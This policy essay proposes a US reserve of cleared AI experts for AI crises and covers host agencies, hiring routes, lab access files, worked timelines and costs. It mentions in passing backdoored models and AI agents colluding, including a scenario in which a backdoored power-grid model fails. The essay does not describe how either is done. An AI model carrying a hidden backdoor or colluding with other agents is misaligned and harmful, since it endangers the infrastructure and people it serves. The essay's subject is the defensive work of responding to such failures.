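A programme office inside a federal agency would recruit independent researchers and people from companies, universities, federally funded research centres and nonprofits. It would choose them for particular skills, such as removing backdoors, tracing contaminated training data or stopping AI agents that have begun to collude. It would sponsor each person's clearance as soon as it accepted them. When an agency asked for help, the office would decide whom to send, so agencies would not compete for the same few specialists.

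Members would serve as special government employees (SGEs), so their usual employers could keep paying them. Someone who unexpectedly passes the 130-day limit in a long crisis remains an SGE until the 365-day period ends. The Institute for Law & AI suggests paying members ordinary federal rates or, if Congress agrees, a capped stipend or higher salaries. It wants employers to make up the difference, for instance by letting company shares keep vesting. That would help a lab employee afford to serve but prolong her conflict of interest. Members would have job protection similar to that of military reservists.

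Former officials told the Institute that civilian reserves are especially prone to confusion about who is in charge, because their members come from different institutions and have rarely worked together. The programme office would therefore run exercises, perhaps twice a year, in which members and agencies work through a simulated crisis and then discuss what went wrong. Holding the exercises alongside major AI conferences would save members a trip. Any classified part would still need a secure room, which a convention centre is unlikely to have.

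The executive branch could set up the corps by itself if the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) created a Schedule A hiring exception and an agency opened the office. The Institute prefers a law, since only Congress can raise the pay limits and provide dedicated money. The law could be short, as Congress often grants special hiring powers in a sentence or two of the annual defence bill. It did so in 2022, when it let the State Department appoint up to 25 people to cyber posts. The law should not require a declared emergency before hiring, because the agency could then recruit nobody in advance.

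### Choosing a host agency

The Institute compares four possible homes for the corps.

| Host | Advantages | Disadvantages |
|---|---|---|
| White House | Prestige; experience of hosting technical teams | Little operational capacity; priorities change with each administration |
| Department of Energy | Many scientists; close ties to universities and industry; responsibility for the power grid | Emergency response is not its main job |
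| Department of Homeland Security (DHS) | Legal powers for emergencies; experience with surge staff | Busy with other priorities; unpopular with some AI researchers |
| National Institute of Standards and Technology | Houses CAISI, which knows the models and the people | Few staff, a heavy workload and little experience of crises |

DHS looks like the strongest sponsor on paper, but several researchers at frontier labs told the Institute that they would be less likely to join a programme it sponsored. They cited its reputation for bureaucracy and objected to some of its work. Their reluctance is a serious drawback because the reserve would rely on volunteers. Alternatively, CAISI could choose and test the members, while the Energy Department, which already runs secure sites and large computers, sponsored their clearances. The two would need to agree beforehand on who could call members up.

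### Government steps since November 2025

In March 2026 the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, proposed a part-time "Tech Force Reserve". Mahmood (2026), in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, suggested that Congress give the Pentagon $100 million to pay the reserve's members and process their security clearances. He also pointed out that the defence secretary could start a smaller pilot immediately under the existing rules for special government employees (SGEs).

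On 5 June President Trump ordered something close to the corps. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directed OPM, in coordination with DHS, to "initiate efforts to establish" an AI National Security Strategic Reserve of experts from outside government within 120 days, by 3 October. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes the task as "establishing" the reserve, but the order requires less, since OPM could meet the deadline merely by starting to plan. The order sets no size, budget, clearance level or date by which members must be ready.

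OPM was not among the Institute's four candidates, but it has one advantage, which is that it can write its own Schedule A exception. Its Tech Force programme started slowly, however, with only about 60 people at work by June, FedScoop reports. Dawn Zimmer, the Energy Department's chief information officer, said in June that bringing in a new recruit still took a long time even when Tech Force had supplied the candidate. Such delays would matter less in a reserve, because members could complete the process before anyone needed their help.

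A shortage of permanent staff to direct the reservists could be a bigger problem. The federal government has lost a net 16,700 technology workers under the current administration, according to Federal News Network's *Trump administration builds on Tech Force model to recruit IT workers* (2026).

The order is also weak because it has no money of its own and a later president could cancel it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *America’s Military Is Racing to Integrate AI. Does It Have the Talent?*, published in June, recommends writing a reserve of already cleared experts into the annual defence bill instead. The House drafts it reviewed contained two related pilots, one to bring Tech Force into the Pentagon and another to recruit quickly in critical technologies, but neither would create a reserve of people who stay in their outside jobs. The two bills to revive the old executive reserve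 come closer, though neither focuses on AI.

### Zero-hour appointments and retainers

An agency that doesn't want to wait for a national corps can sign up experts one at a time. Under a zero-hour appointment, the expert becomes a federal employee who works only when the agency calls. The agency can obtain the clearance, issue the badge and test the computer before it first calls. Critical-need appointments run out after 60 days, so company staff would need an intermittent expert or consultant appointment, and professors could use the Schedule A exception for faculty.

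A retainer contract achieves much the same result. In the Institute's version, experts stay available and bill only for the hours they work. The supplier earns money from the arrangement, so it has more reason to release its people.

An ordinary standing contract would be too slow for a three-day emergency, because each order under it takes weeks. The agency would therefore have to place the order in advance too, worded broadly enough to cover several kinds of failure and with a small sum already committed. Paying experts only for hours worked also gives them little reason to stay available. An annual fee of, say, $5,000 could pay for a promise to answer within 12 hours and attend exercises.

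Retainers with frontier labs carry a political risk. The June memorandum directs agencies that run national security systems to end contracts with companies whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with its policies, unless the agency head grants a waiver of up to a year. A lab that fell out with the administration could lose its retainer shortly before the government needed its engineers. Nonprofits and federally funded research centres are probably safer partners.

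| | Reserve corps | Zero-hour appointments | Retainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| New law | Preferable, mainly for pay, funding and job protection | Not needed | Not needed |
| Conflict rules | Federal ethics law | Federal ethics law | Rules on the supplier's conflicts |
| Non-citizens | Excluded, because members need clearances | Seldom possible | Possible for unclassified work |
| Joint exercises | Twice a year | Up to each agency | Harder to organise |
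| Sharing experts between agencies | Handled by one office | Needs a separate agreement | Depends on the contract |

The corps is in effect a large, centrally run set of zero-hour appointments, with exercises and job protection added. An agency could therefore start with 20 such appointments and retainers at two or three nonprofits, then transfer the people to the corps if Congress created it.

### The file a lab could keep

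A security clearance and a federal badge do not give a reservist access to a company's model. Each lab could keep a file on perhaps 30 outsiders it is prepared to admit, and settle most of the details of their access in advance, while its lawyers and security staff have time.

| Contents | What the lab can settle beforehand | What remains on the day |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality agreement | Terms on publication, inventions and reports to government | Any secret particular to the incident |
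| Background check | Identity, work history and ties to rivals | Changes since the last check |
| Legal status | Citizenship, visa limits and the employer's release | Any new export order |
| Account and computer | Security key, permissions for each type of task, a test login | Switching the account on |
| Host | A named engineer and a deputy | Choosing which logs and which copy of the model to show |

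The account needs the most care, because an unused login is an easy target for an intruder. The lab should keep it disabled and require both the host and a security officer to enable it. The expert would log in twice a year, run a standard test on a harmless model and log out. This would reveal a lost key or a change in the lab's software months before it could delay a repair. If the host engineer leaves the company and nobody updates the file, the expert may spend the first morning of a crisis trying to find someone who can let them in.

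Labs can check references and criminal records, but they cannot search intelligence files. The June memorandum may help, because it told defence, energy and intelligence officials to form partnerships with willing companies to protect advanced AI, which could include help with vetting personnel. It was meant to stop theft and does not mention visiting experts, but the same checks would suit them. Some researchers might reasonably object to a government check for work that involves no government secrets, so labs should make it optional and offer those who decline a supervised session instead of an account.

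Government and labs would also have to compare lists. If CAISI had prepared 200 people and a lab had prepared 30 others, none of them would be ready for a task that required preparation by both organisations. When they joined, members could agree to let the programme office share their names with the labs.

A lab can still refuse to admit an expert whose file is complete. The file could at least name the executive who decides and set a time limit, such as four hours.

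### Four experts with and without preparation

Suppose the operators' failed power-grid model came from a company called Lab B, and four people could help find the backdoor. The calculations below use these durations, in calendar days.

| Step | Days | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Critical-need appointment | 14 | Upper end of the Institute's estimate |
| Federal badge, computer and accounts | 21 | The usual "few weeks" |
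| Top Secret clearance | 243 | Average for contractor staff in spring 2026 |
| British Security Check | 35 | The 2023 target |
| Urgent contract with a nonprofit | 28 | Assumption |
| Lab B's agreement, background check and account | 14 | Assumption |

With everything prepared, each person needs one day to get away from work and another to travel and log in, so they could start on day 2 if Lab B agreed immediately.

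#### The academic

Without advance preparation, an American professor who has never held a clearance waits 14 days for an appointment and another 21 for a badge and accounts. Lab B's checks and her talks with the university about leave take place during those 21 days. She starts on day 35, a week before the six-week deadline. If the clock on her 60-day appointment began when she was appointed, she has 39 days left. She can't start classified work until day 257, 75 days after the six-month deadline.

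An interim clearance could help. One person the Institute interviewed said the Pentagon had begun to issue these within days or weeks. If the expert had a clean record and her interim clearance arrived 28 days after her appointment, she would see some classified material on day 42, the last day of the six weeks.

If the agency and Lab B have both fully prepared, she can start work on day 2, including on classified files if the agency has a secure room with suitable computers. She would wait 14 days if only the agency had prepared, and 35 days if only Lab B had. Even with full preparation, she may be ill, unwilling or busy when she is needed.

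#### The lab employee

The researcher at Lab A with $3 million in unlisted shares and stock units has the same longest chain of steps as the professor, so she too could start on day 35. But a damaging report on Lab B might benefit Lab A, so she could not assess Lab B's model without a waiver, which an ethics official might well refuse. She could probably do only work that does not directly affect Lab A's value, such as helping to write a general detection tool for grid operators.

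Before a crisis, an ethics official could sort the engineer's likely tasks into those she may do, those that would need a waiver and those she must avoid, so that she could start on the permitted tasks on day 2. Lab A could also let her units vest early so that she could sell them, and the Institute notes that SGE status would let her keep the proceeds. That would resolve the problem of her shares, but she would still have her job at Lab A, and Lab B would still be reluctant to show its methods to a competitor's engineer.

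If the failed model had come from Lab A, she could have helped from the first day as the company's representative, without any preparation.

#### The visa holder

A Canadian on an H-1B visa works for a testing nonprofit. The government would hire the nonprofit, so he needs no federal appointment, only confirmation that the work matches his visa paperwork. The contract takes 28 days and Lab B's checks take another 14, so he starts on day 42, the last day of the six weeks. If the nonprofit were already on retainer with the order placed, and Lab B already had a file on him, he could start on day 2.

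An export order like the one in June 2026 would delay an expert more if he were prepared. Suppose the order began on the day of the request and lasted 18 days. It would not delay an unprepared expert, because he would still be waiting for his contract when the order ended. If he were prepared, he would be ready on day 2 but have to wait until about day 18. An exemption agreed in advance with the Commerce Department would prevent that wait.

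#### The former DeepMind researcher

A British researcher has resigned from Google DeepMind and has eight months of garden leave left. British operators use the same grid model, and the UK AI Security Institute wants her help. If DeepMind took ten days to consent and the Security Check then took 35, she could start on day 45, three days late for the six-week deadline. If DeepMind refused, she would have to wait about 240 days and miss all three deadlines.

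A signed release and a completed check would let her start on day 2. She should ask for the release when she joins the reserve, because DeepMind will have less reason to grant it once she announces she is leaving for a rival. Her duty of confidentiality would remain, and she would still be a poor choice to judge a Google model.

| Expert | Longest chain without preparation | Deadlines met without preparation | Deadlines met with preparation | What preparation cannot fix |
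|---|---|---|---|---|
| US academic | Appointment, then badge: day 35. Classified work: day 257 | Six weeks and six months; none for classified work | All three | Her availability on the day |
| Lab employee with equity | Appointment, then badge: day 35. Classified work: day 257 | Six weeks and six months, for permitted tasks only | All three, for permitted tasks only | Her employer's stake in the result |
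| Visa holder at a nonprofit | Contract, then lab checks: day 42 | Six weeks, just, and six months | All three, for unclassified work | No clearance; a sudden export order |
| Former DeepMind researcher | Consent, then vetting: day 45, or about day 240 if DeepMind refuses | Six months, if DeepMind consents | All three | Her duty to keep DeepMind's secrets |

The day counts depend on assumptions, and the ones for the urgent contract and Lab B's checks are guesses. Doubling the time for Lab B's checks would delay the professor by seven days, to the last day of the six weeks, and the visa holder by 14 days. But nobody in the table would meet the three-day deadline without preparation, even if the estimates were far off.

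### The cost of 200 cleared experts

Clearing 200 people would cost just over $1 million, at a little over $5,000 for each first Top Secret clearance, not including any charge for priority processing. If the agency submitted all the forms on 1 January 2027 and the cases took the average time, the clearances would arrive around the start of September.

Upkeep costs more. The estimate below assumes that each year a fifth of the members leave and need replacing, and everyone attends two exercises of two days each. It covers members' pay at about $627 a day (the top basic federal rate in 2025), $1,500 for each trip, and an office of eight people at $200,000 each, including benefits.

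| Item | First year | Each later year |
|---|---|---|
| Clearances | $1.0 million | $0.2 million |
| Pay during exercises | $0.5 million | $0.5 million |
| Travel | $0.6 million | $0.6 million |
| Programme office | $1.6 million | $1.6 million |
| Total | $3.7 million | $2.9 million |

The reserve would cost about $15 million over five years, and clearances account for only 12% of that. The annual upkeep of $2.9 million is small by federal standards but more than a quarter of CAISI's regular budget, so CAISI could not pay for it without new money. Calling up 50 members for 30 working days would add about $940,000 in pay. The table's largest omission is secure computing. A classified system that can run a frontier model could cost more than everything in the table combined, though other parts of government would use it too.

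Mahmood's $100 million would pay for far more than this, including regular part-time work by members. The smaller figure is more realistic for a reserve whose members only train and wait. An agency could test the idea with 20 people, using much less than a tenth of the staff time needed to design a new national programme.

### Objections to a standing reserve

Clearances can lapse after two years without classified work, and the Institute leaves the question of how to maintain them to later researchers. A classified briefing at one exercise a year should be enough to prevent a lapse, as long as it covers something members need to know. Members also have to report foreign travel and avoid illegal drugs while they hold a clearance, and some will leave for that reason.

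Applying early helps people who have used drugs in the past. Agencies often reject applicants who have used them within the previous 365 days. Someone who stops in January 2027 would have a better chance if they applied in January 2028, but they can wait that long only if there is no emergency yet.

Skills become outdated too. The Institute replies that members stay current through their ordinary jobs, which is an advantage over permanent staff who have left the field. But the list will always lag behind new research. If someone invents a better way to find backdoors and the office recruits her that same week in January, an average clearance would arrive in September. The office should therefore keep a second list of uncleared specialists who can start on unclassified work, and ask members to repeat a practical test every two years.

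Employers may refuse to release people in a crisis. Job protection stops a company from dismissing someone who serves, but a manager can still press that person to stay. More than two dozen companies have joined Tech Force as partners, according to FedScoop's *Cisco, Scale AI among new batch of Tech Force partners*, and OPM could also ask them to sign agreements to release staff in a crisis.

The office can also spread the risk by enrolling at least three people with each important skill, all from different employers. If each employer independently had a one-in-three chance of refusing, all three would refuse only about 4% of the time. But a crisis that threatened every lab would make them more likely to refuse together, so at least one of the three people should work at a university or a nonprofit.

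The reserve could also end up consisting of well-connected citizens. The Pentagon's version of Tech Force accepts only US citizens, as Jamison reports in *OPM, DOW Launch War Force Recruiting Initiative* (2026), and a reserve built around clearances would have to do the same. Managers without technical knowledge would also be tempted to pick people they had heard of. The uncleared list could include visa holders and permanent residents, which partly answers this objection, and an open test of skill would help independent researchers without a famous employer. Neither step would give non-citizens access to secrets, so citizens would still fill the posts that deal with intelligence.

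The hardest objection to answer is that membership could make researchers less independent. A researcher who hopes to keep her place may hesitate to criticise the government or a lab that has agreed to admit her. Access to compartmented intelligence would also bring a lifelong duty to submit some of her writing for review. The programme office can limit the second problem by clearing most members only to Top Secret and reserving compartmented access for a few volunteers who accept the terms. Fixed two-year memberships, during which the office could remove someone only for misconduct or a security problem, would reduce the pressure to stay quiet.

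Some of the pressure would remain, since the office could still decline to renew a critic's membership. Some of the best evaluators may prefer to stay outside the reserve for that reason. An agency could still call them in an emergency if a lab had them on file and they were willing to work without classified information.
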